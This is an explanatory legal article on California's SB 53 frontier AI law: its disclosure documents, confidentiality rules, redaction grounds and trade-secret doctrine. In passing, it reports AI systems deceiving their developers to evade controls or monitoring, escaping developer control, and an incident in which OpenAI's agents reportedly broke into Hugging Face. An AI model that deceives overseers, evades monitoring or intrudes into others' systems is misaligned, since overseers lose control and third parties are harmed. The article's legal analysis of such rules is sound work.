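# Redactions, Trade Secrets and Public-Records Exemptions in California's Frontier AI Law

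## What the law publishes and what it sends to the state in confidence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader bill (SB 1047) the year before, signed it on 29 September 2025. Its duties began on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to enact a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch". The law relies on developers to document and disclose their practices, and the state does not license developers or approve models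 in advance.

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers and places extra duties on large ones. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a model can cross the threshold well after its first training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The penalty section names only large frontier developers. They risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. The Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and send its first recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027.

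Nearly every document under the Act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

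- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both a specified route to harm, such as a weapon, and harm that reaches the casualty or damage figure. News summaries tend to blur this. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion of theft or damage as alternatives, so a weapon looks sufficient by itself. The definition also excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of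 software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### Six documents, two secrecy rules

The developer publishes some of the documents on its own website. Before any outsider reads them, it may redact specific information on grounds such as trade secrets or cybersecurity. Other documents go to the government unpublished, and the Act exempts them from the California Public Records Act. This exemption applies when someone asks an agency for a report it already has.

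That agency is usually the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which prepares for and responds to earthquakes, floods, wildfires and cyberattacks. Cal OES is not an AI regulator, and *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, includes the criticism that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior.

Anyone can make a public-records request to inspect or copy a record that a state or local agency holds. The Public Records Act requires the agency to produce the record unless an exemption applies, and the state constitution also protects this right of access. A request is little use for obtaining redacted text, because the unredacted copy stays with the developer.

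| Document | Who writes it | When | Who receives it | Secrecy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Standing document, with a review at least once a year | The public, on the developer's website | Redaction by the developer |
| Changed framework, with justification | Large frontier developer | Within 30 days of a material change | The public, on the developer's website | Redaction by the developer |
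| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website | Redaction by the developer |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing | Cal OES | Public-records exemption |
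| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer; members of the public may also file | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is an imminent risk | Cal OES; for the 24-hour disclosure, an appropriate authority such as the police | Public-records exemption, for reports submitted to Cal OES |
| Covered employee's report | Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | No deadline | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | Public-records exemption |

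### On the developer's website

The other published documents refer back to the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten matters. These include the capability thresholds at which it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models in-house. The statute specifies the topics but lets the developer decide the substance, including the thresholds.

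A company must comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. The framework is in effect a rule that the company writes and the state enforces. A redaction in the framework can hide part of that rule, which is more serious than hiding a detail about a product.

When the developer materially modifies the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of a change after it has taken effect. The Act does not define "material", and the developer initially decides whether a change qualifies.

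In the transparency report for a particular model, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that developers commonly release with a model.

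The law requires a developer to publish only "summaries" of its assessments, so the developer can keep the assessments themselves confidential. If it redacts part of a published summary, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy permit. But it doesn't have to explain what it leaves out by writing a shorter summary, because that isn't a redaction. Although the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies, a short summary isn't necessarily false or misleading.

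### In confidence

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A model that a company uses only in-house therefore needs no transparency report.

Large frontier developers send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They file it through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The public can read the framework's general account of how a developer handles risk from internal use, but only the state receives the developer's findings about a particular unreleased model, unless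 the developer chooses to publish them.

Incident reports go through the same portal. A critical safety incident is any one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

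Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. The list is narrower than early coverage suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems" as examples of what companies would have to report. A cyberattack that injures no one and does less than $1 billion in damage is outside the definition unless it also involves deception of the kind just described. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the breach did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

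A developer must report a qualifying incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. If the developer learns more, it may file an amended report but does not have to. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as a police force or public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, and it is unclear from this wording whether a developer that has alerted the police must still report to Cal OES.

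Cal OES might also receive nothing because it can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's. A developer that opts into the federal rule then satisfies the state duty by complying with it, even if that rule involves no report to California.

State recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that at the start of December lawmakers had drafted AI safety bills but not passed them, so the 15-day deadline and the four kinds of incident still stand.

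The covered employee's report is the only one of the six that the company does not control. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a developer's staff. A frontier developer may not prevent such an employee from making a disclosure, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. This protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists.

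Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. The whistleblower sections use slightly wider definitions than those above. They cover models below the computing threshold and count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property loss. The wider wording affects which employees qualify for protection, but does not expand what the developer must report.

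### The Legislature's two sets of findings

California's constitution allows a statute to limit public access to government records only if the Legislature makes findings that show what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protecting. The Act therefore closes with a finding in favor of secrecy, although its opening findings favor openness.

The Legislature declared in the opening findings that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and it named "public-facing information sharing" as a key instrument. It also found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, so mandatory reporting was necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. When he signed the bill, Newsom said in a statement that it "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves".

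In the law's closing finding, the Legislature found that incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and covered employees' reports may contain information whose release "could threaten public safety" or hamper the handling of an incident. The finding does not mention trade secrets, the first ground in the redaction clause. Although the Legislature found only that these reports may contain dangerous information, the exemption covers all of them, including any that do not.

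The two sets of findings are fairly easy to reconcile for incident reports. A separate opening finding describes prompt incident reporting as a way for public authorities to monitor and respond, which they can do without publishing anything. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a similar division of labor, in which companies disclose their practices and the evidence behind them and government bodies verify the claims.

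The confidentiality of internal-use summaries is harder to reconcile with the Act's findings. The Legislature found that, as companies conduct internal research on the effects of their technology, public trust "would significantly benefit from access to information" about frontier capabilities. A developer's assessment of the risks of its own unreleased models is clearly such research, but the Act has the developer send a summary to Cal OES and exempts that summary from public-records requests.

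## The redaction clause, step by step

The redaction clause, section 22757.12(f) of the Business and Professions Code, is two sentences long. The first lets a frontier developer redact the documents it publishes on its website on five grounds. The second requires the developer to tell readers about a redaction and to keep the redacted text for five years. The Act doesn't define several key words, so a developer that applies the clause also has to interpret it.

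### Which documents the clause covers

The permission to redact applies when "a frontier developer publishes documents to comply with this section". Section 22757.12 requires three publications: the frontier AI framework, any materially changed framework with its justification, and the transparency report. The permission covers all three, but summaries of the law tend to mention only one. The Future of Privacy Forum describes redactions to the framework, while Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a law-firm blog post, describes redactions to transparency reports.

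The clause doesn't cover documents that a developer publishes voluntarily. A company can cut whatever it likes from a research paper that the section doesn't require, without giving a reason. The boundary is harder to find in a system card that doubles as a transparency report, because such a card usually includes much that the Act doesn't require. On a literal reading, the developer needs a ground and a notice to redact a catastrophic-risk result in the card, but not to redact a score for coding ability. Readers may be unable to tell whether a given redaction required them.

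The clause does not mention what a developer sends to Cal OES. The same section requires the developer to send internal-use summaries, but the developer "transmits" them and does not publish them. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, 22757.13. Andrea Martinez, in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, concludes that a developer presumably cannot redact what it submits only to the government.

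The bill's history supports her. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, shows that the draft required large developers to publish their internal-use assessments and that its notice and retention duties covered "internal use reports" by name. By September, legislators had turned those assessments into confidential summaries for Cal OES and dropped the phrase from the duties. They had replaced redaction with confidentiality for these assessments, since a company has little need to redact a document that the public never sees.

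Even so, Cal OES may not receive much detail. The internal-use document is a summary, and an incident report needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that heavily redacted its submission would be taking a legal risk, when it could simply write a vaguer one. Martinez also raises the problem of other companies' information, since an internal assessment may contain data that the developer licensed under a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law compels, but the exception may not cover the Act's optional disclosures, such as an amended incident report.

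### Who decides, and what "necessary" means

The developer decides what to redact. The clause says that it "may make redactions", and no agency has to approve them or be told about them before the document goes online. Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticized this arrangement in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, two weeks before Newsom signed the bill. He was writing about similar bills in four states, and he objected that they let developers redact without any process for verifying or contesting the result. The enacted clause has no such process either. If a large developer redacts too much, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, but only after learning enough to bring a case.

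The main limit is the word "necessary". A redaction must be necessary to protect one of four interests, or to comply with the law. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, describes these as "narrow redactions" that a developer may make "only as necessary". The Act does not define the word, but on an ordinary reading a redaction has to pass two tests:

- Publishing the passage would harm the interest in question.
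- A smaller cut would not prevent that harm.

Suppose a paragraph describes ten security measures, and disclosing one of them would help an intruder. The developer may remove that one. If it removes the whole paragraph, it fails the second test, because disclosing the other nine would be harmless.

A developer may remove any passage that would give away a trade secret, however badly readers need it to understand the danger, because the necessity requirement involves no weighing of the public interest. Hattingh's more basic complaint was that the bills resolved every conflict between trade secrecy and public knowledge in favor of secrecy, so a company could make its public document incomprehensible and still comply. A court might object to a fully redacted framework, since the clause allows redactions "to those documents" and so presupposes that a document remains. But the clause sets no minimum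 for what must be left.

The word does rule out redacting a passage for convenience, for example because it is embarrassing or because a plaintiff's lawyer could use it. The Legislature also declined to go as far as the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted. Their joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September 2025, asked for a rule under which developers would not have to disclose trade secrets, cybersecurity information or "other confidential or proprietary information". That last category is not among the five grounds for redaction, so marking a page "confidential" is not enough.

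Law firms have warned their clients against redacting too much and too little. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) cautions against "excessive redaction" that would make a disclosure less useful. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) advises developers to review documents before publication to avoid accidentally disclosing proprietary data. A company that publishes a trade secret loses it immediately and permanently, but excessive redaction hurts the company only if somebody finds out, so a careful lawyer who is in doubt about a passage will probably black it out.

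### The five grounds

**Trade secrets** are, roughly, facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them and that the company takes care to keep secret. An example would be a cheap method of generating test questions that a rival could copy from a one-paragraph description. The clause protects only "the frontier developer's trade secrets", so the developer needs a different ground to remove an outside testing firm's secret method from a transparency report.

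**The developer's cybersecurity.** A developer could redact the name and version of the software that checks the identity of staff who open its model weights. Developers will often use this ground, because the framework must describe how the company secures its unreleased weights, and those details are useful to thieves. Companies also have reason to be brief about security because, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, a developer is legally bound to follow the security practices it announces.

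The cybersecurity ground, too, covers only the developer's own interest. If a model in testing finds an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals use, publishing the flaw would endanger the hospitals' cybersecurity but not the developer's. The developer would then have to rely on the public safety ground to redact it.

**Public safety.** Here the clause does not limit whose safety counts. A developer could remove the exact prompts its testers used to get a model to help with a nerve agent. The Act does not define "public safety", and a company could argue that almost any fact about weaknesses in its safeguards would help someone misuse the model. The necessity test therefore matters most here. If the report says that the safeguards failed in 3 of 100 attempts, an attacker learns very little, and readers learn something they need to know. Publishing the wording of the three successful prompts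 could help an attacker much more, so removing it is easier to justify.

**National security of the United States.** A developer could use this ground to redact a detailed finding, from a test run jointly with a federal laboratory, about which parts of nuclear-weapon design a model can explain correctly. The developer makes this judgment too, because the clause doesn't require the government to have classified the information or asked the developer to withhold it. This ground doesn't cover a threat to another country's security, although the developer might be able to describe it as a threat to public safety.

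**Compliance with federal or state law.** Under this ground, the developer has to point to a law that forbids publication, but not to any harm. Federal law restricts the release of classified information, for example, and a privacy statute might prevent a company from naming someone who took part in a test. A foreign law does not qualify.

A private contract, such as one protecting the testing firm's secret method, isn't a law either. Martinez suggests that a developer may try to get around this by arguing that trade-secret law, or the state law governing confidentiality agreements, obliges it to protect a partner's information. She adds that it is unclear which justifications would be good enough and how much redaction they would support. The developer could breach its agreement by redacting too little or violate the Act by redacting too much, so she advises companies to rewrite their agreements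 to allow the disclosures the Act requires.

Under section 5(d), the Act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract with the federal government. If a company's contract with a federal agency forbids it to publish the results of a joint test, the company doesn't have to publish them, and it doesn't need the redaction clause to withhold them. If the contract also forbids the company to mention the test, the company presumably doesn't have to give notice either, and readers would see a document that looks complete.

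### What the developer must do after a redaction

A developer that redacts a document must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in every version it publishes. The Act defines neither term. "Character" most naturally means the kind of information that is missing, such as a test result or a security procedure, and "justification" means the ground for the redaction and the reason it applies. Because the description has to be in the document itself, a blog post or an answer to a journalist would not be enough. A company that revises its framework and keeps an old redaction must keep the description too.

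The trade associations opposed this duty, arguing in their letter that having developers justify redactions was "less effective" than not requiring the sensitive information. The Legislature kept the duty. The notice is usually the only evidence an outside reader has of what was redacted.

The Act does not make clear how much the notice must reveal. The developer has to describe the redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", which is sensible, since a precise description could do as much damage as publishing the redacted text. But the Act does not specify whether each redaction needs its own notice, whether the notice must name one of the five grounds, or whether the developer must show the location and length of each cut. Hattingh noted that the bills had no specific rules for what counts as a sufficient justification, which gave companies "considerable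 flexibility".

In an extreme case, the notice could contain almost no detail. As Hattingh explains, the mere fact that a company has achieved a certain capability can be a trade secret. A notice that read "we removed a result showing that the model can do this" would then reveal the secret, so the company could write "we removed one assessment result" instead. It is a stretch to read the clause as permission to conceal the redaction altogether, because the wording limits only how fully a developer must describe it. That reading would be plausible only if disclosing that something had been redacted would itself cause the harm.

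The second duty is to "retain the unredacted information for five years". The Act does not say when the five years begin. If they run from first publication, a company that redacted its framework on 1 January 2026 could discard the redacted text on 1 January 2031. Because a framework is a standing document, the passage might still be in force then, and the company would be destroying the only full copy of a rule it still has to obey. A cautious developer would therefore count from the last published version that contains the redaction, which avoids this result and fits the purpose of keeping a copy.

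The duty covers only the redacted information. The company doesn't have to deposit a copy with the state, and the Act gives no agency an express right to request one. The clause also doesn't require the company to keep the full assessments it summarized for publication.

### A worked example

Suppose that a large frontier developer, invented for this purpose, has the following paragraph in the internal version of its framework:

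> We treat a model as dangerous in biology once it scores 60 percent on our virology test, the average score of the specialists who took it. One question reads: *(the full question follows, naming a virus and a laboratory step that often fails when people grow it)*. We store the weights of any such model on servers where two senior staff must approve every export. The software that monitors those servers restarts early each Sunday and records nothing for eleven minutes.

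The company should publish the 60 percent threshold because no ground for redaction applies to it. A competitor who reads the number learns nothing about how to build a model or write a test, so a trade-secret claim is weak. The number also doesn't help anyone make a weapon or break into a server. It determines when the company must protect its weights, and without it no outsider could tell whether the company had followed its own rule.

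Public safety is a good ground for redacting the test question, because a reader could learn from it which step is difficult and worth studying. The company should still disclose that the test is about virology and that specialists took it. Public safety would not justify redacting a question from an ordinary textbook, since publishing it again would add no danger. The company might also want to keep the question secret because, once online, it can end up in the training data of future models, which then score well without understanding the subject. That is a real problem for test designers, but it is not one of the five grounds, so the company would still have to show that the question was a trade secret or a danger to the public.

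**The security of the weights.** The company can keep the sentence about two approvals, because a thief gains little from it and readers learn how strict the control is. An intruder could learn exactly when to attack from the sentence about the eleven minutes, so the company may remove all of it to protect its cybersecurity. The company therefore publishes two of the paragraph's four sentences in full, removes one, and blacks out the text of the question in the other.

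An adequate notice might read:

> We removed two passages from this paragraph. The first, a test question about growing a virus, could help someone make a biological weapon, so we removed it to protect public safety. The second, a sentence about how we monitor the servers that hold model weights, could help an intruder, so we removed it to protect our cybersecurity.

This notice describes the kind of information missing from each passage and gives the reason. It does not mention that the monitoring software restarts. A reference to "the times when monitoring is off" would alert an intruder to a gap, and the qualification about "concerns" allows a developer to leave out this sort of detail.

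An inadequate notice might read:

> We have redacted portions of this framework to protect confidential, proprietary and security-sensitive information.

Two of the three adjectives match no ground in the clause. The company does not say in the notice what kind of information it removed, and the notice would read the same if the company had wrongly blacked out the 60 percent. The company could easily have said more without endangering anyone. The Act sets no standard of detail, so the company's lawyers could still defend the sentence, but they would have to explain how it describes the "character" of the redaction.

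### Leaving information out instead

The company has a simpler option. It can write a different paragraph for publication:

> We define thresholds for biological risk with the help of outside specialists, test our models against them, and restrict access to the weights of any model that reaches one.

The threshold, the question and the monitoring gap are all gone. Since the company has blacked nothing out, it owes readers no notice and does not have to keep anything for five years. It also hasn't committed itself to act at 60 percent, so it can decide later what score is high enough. If it had redacted the number instead, it would presumably still be bound by that commitment, because the number would remain part of its framework even though the public couldn't read it.

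The Act's wording allows this. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, and a large developer's transparency report must contain "summaries" of its assessments and their results. Legislators weakened both requirements from the July draft, which required each developer to describe its protocol "in specific detail" and to publish the results of any risk assessment, together with its reasons for deploying a model that would pose a catastrophic risk. In their September letter, the trade associations thanked Senator Wiener for changing the level of detail in the framework and for the move to summaries. The Assembly committee noted in its analysis that month that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Under the Act, developers are encouraged but "not required" to match industry best practice in their transparency reports, so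 the legal minimum can be lower than what good companies already do.

Critics of the law read it the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the Act would let a big company state, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Kodama and Chen note that New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California's does. Hattingh writes that even if legislators tightened the redaction rules as he proposed, developers would keep "significant freedom" over what to put in their documents and how to frame it.

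Redaction has a limit, however, because a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework complies only if it describes how the company approaches all ten matters. Writing "we use capability thresholds" doesn't describe how the company defines them. A summary of results must also contain some results. Oddly, a company that honestly describes weak safety practices therefore complies more easily than one that vaguely describes strong practices. The bill also instructs courts to construe the Act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and the Legislature passed it partly because voluntary reporting had fallen short.

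The ban on materially false or misleading statements sets another limit. A summary that reports nine reassuring results and omits an alarming tenth may mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company that had the tenth result in its files would find it hard to claim that exception.

Some law firms describe the duties as stricter than this. ZwillGen tells developers that they may have to update their existing documents to meet "the level of specificity mandated by SB 53". Latham & Watkins writes of "detailed" transparency reports in which developers must publish the results of their assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* also says that reports must disclose the results, without using the word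 "summaries". These descriptions overstate what the text requires, because "summaries" applies to both the assessments and the results. They do suggest that lawyers will advise cautious clients to publish more than the minimum.

On balance, a developer can safely omit supporting detail, such as the test question and the eleven minutes, because the Act does not require it. Being vague about something the Act names, such as thresholds, results or the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, is riskier. The 60 percent threshold is a difficult case because the Attorney General could argue that a developer has not described how it defines a threshold if it won't say what the threshold is. The developer could answer that the Legislature deleted the words "in specific detail", which is probably the better argument. If that argument is right, the developer may leave the number out, even though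 the redaction clause would not let it black the number out.

A company can omit information most easily from the first version of its framework. Once it has published the 60 percent, deleting it would very likely be a material modification, which the company would have to justify publicly, and anyone who had kept the old version could compare the two. If a company had a voluntary framework online before 2026, readers can compare that with its first framework under the Act, though the company doesn't have to justify the differences. Many companies had one. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the companies the Act would cover were "basically already doing these things".

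## Trade secrets as a ground for redaction

The Act defines twelve terms, including "model weight" and "property", but not "trade secret". The natural places for developers to look for its meaning are California's Civil Code, which has a general definition, and its Evidence Code, which gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to refuse to reveal it in legal proceedings.

### The general definition

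In 1984 California enacted its version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Section 3426.1(d) of the Civil Code, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defines a trade secret as information that derives independent economic value from not being generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Almost any kind of information can qualify, including a formula, a method or a compilation.

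AI developers usually pass the secrecy test because they restrict internal documents to certain staff and have outside testers sign confidentiality agreements. Sharing a trade secret on those terms doesn't end its protection. But a company can't claim that a description of a testing method is a trade secret if it already published that description in a system card.

The value test is harder to pass, though California's definition is looser than the federal one. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, explains that under federal law, information is not a trade secret if others could readily ascertain it by proper means. California's definition omits that condition, according to *Anything but Uniform* (2015), a comparison of state laws by the law firm Snell & Wilmer. A California developer can therefore at least try to claim as a trade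 secret a fact that a rival could discover with a few days of testing.

The Civil Code definition does not automatically govern the Act, since it begins "As used in this title" (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023) and the redaction clause is in a different code. A court would probably use it anyway, as courts generally presume that a legislature using an established legal term intends its established meaning. The Attorney General could argue for the narrower federal definition, because the Legislature told courts to construe the Act liberally in favor of its purposes. The choice of definition would matter only for facts that outsiders could easily find out.

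### The privilege in the Evidence Code

Section 1060 of the Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it and prevent others from disclosing it. The privilege does not apply if allowing it would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice", a limit that the redaction clause lacks. If a court read that limit into the Act, a developer could not redact a genuine trade secret to hide, for example, that it had rigged a safety test.

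That reading is strained. The Evidence Code's privileges apply in proceedings where the law can compel testimony, such as trials and official investigations, and posting a framework on a website is not such a proceeding. The redaction clause is also a separate permission with its own conditions, and it does not mention section 1060. The Act already deals with fraud through its ban on materially false or misleading statements, which weakens the best argument for the reading, that the Legislature can hardly have meant to protect fraud.

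Section 1060 would apply directly if a redaction led to a lawsuit and the Attorney General demanded the unredacted copy. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a dispute over secret rubber formulas for tires, the California Court of Appeal set out how judges handle such a demand. The company must show that the information is a trade secret, and the other side must then show that it needs the information to prove its case. The judge can limit disclosure to the other side's lawyers, so the company could lose its claim of privilege without the public learning the secret.

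### What qualifies in a safety document

Safeguard designs qualify most easily as trade secrets. If a company finds a cheap way to train a classifier, a smaller program that screens users' requests for dangerous content, a rival could copy the method and save months of work, so keeping it secret is clearly valuable. The fact that the company uses a classifier is harder to protect, because many developers use them and this is well known in the field.

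**Amounts of computing power** are also a fairly strong case. A rival could use the exact figure for a training run to estimate what the model cost and how much of its improvement came from better methods. Developers guard these numbers. A court brief by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) quotes a Stanford index's finding that developers are least transparent about matters such as training data and computing power. Outsiders publish estimates, but an estimate doesn't make the exact figure generally known. The Act doesn't require developers to publish the figure, so the question of redaction arises mainly when a company uses computing power as a trigger in its framework, for example by promising new tests whenever a model uses four times as much as the last one. A rival could learn very little from that multiple.

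The strength of a trade-secret claim varies more for **evaluation results**, depending on whether outsiders can reproduce them. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can run a public test on it and get roughly the same score, so keeping the score secret has little value, even under California's looser definition of a trade secret. The claim is stronger for a result outsiders can't reproduce, such as the score of an unreleased version without safeguards, because a sudden jump in that score might alert rivals that a new training technique works. Even then, the developer could often protect the secret by giving a range or leaving out the technique's name, and readers would still learn how dangerous the model is.

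Security controls fit the definition of a trade secret awkwardly. A company keeps them secret mostly to guard against thieves, and a competitor gains little from learning how many people must approve an export of model weights. A novel security tool that the company built itself could be a trade secret. For ordinary controls, cybersecurity is the better ground for redaction, because a developer that can use it doesn't need to prove economic value.

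Capability thresholds, like the 60 percent score in the virology example, rarely qualify as trade secrets. If the threshold is a score on a private test, the test's design may well be a trade secret, but that would justify redacting only the design.

Trade secret claims over known failures are the most contentious. The knowledge that an approach doesn't work can be a trade secret, because rivals who lack it may waste money trying the same thing. A developer could make this claim for a failed attempt to train deception out of a model, but would struggle to make it for the failure rate of a safeguard in a product already on sale. Keeping that rate secret benefits the company mainly by withholding it from customers, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers rather than from competitors.

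Trade-secret law protects a company's lead over its competitors. An internal memo that would lose the company a lawsuit or embarrass its chief executive gives competitors nothing to use, so the harm from publishing it doesn't make it a trade secret. A company could argue that avoiding such harm has economic value, and the argument has some surface appeal because California's definition refers to information "not being generally known to the public." But if that were enough, every concealed defect would be a trade secret, and companies would have the strongest claim to secrecy over their worst products.

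### Forced disclosure as a taking of property

The redaction right also helps protect the Act from a constitutional challenge. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret can be property, and publication destroys it, so a law that forces publication may amount to a taking.

The Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in 1984. Monsanto made pesticides, and to register them for sale it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on their health and environmental effects. Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the agency disclose much of this research and rely on it when considering competitors' products. Monsanto sued. The Court held that the research was property to the extent that Missouri law treated it as a trade secret. Whether disclosure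 took that property depended mainly on whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it submitted the data, so the answer varied with the date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA used or disclosed the data contrary to that promise |
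| After September 1978 | Only limited protection, under terms the company knew in advance | No |

The Court denied Monsanto an injunction, even for the middle period, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterward. It added in a footnote that the government does not take a trade secret when publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall. The company loses money because customers value the product less, not because it has lost an edge over its competitors. By the same reasoning, a developer could not base a takings claim on readers learning from its transparency report that a safeguard often fails.

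*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) reached the opposite result. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's additives, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The companies had spent heavily on keeping their recipes secret. The full First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them, although the judges in the majority did not agree on all the reasoning. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion applied the Supreme Court's usual test for regulations that reduce the value of property. Under this test, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. Torruella found that publication would destroy the recipes' value and that the state had shown little evidence of a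 health benefit. Massachusetts argued that the companies had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell there, as Monsanto had by seeking registration. Torruella rejected the comparison because he did not consider permission to keep selling a lawful product a special benefit that the state could offer in exchange for a trade secret.

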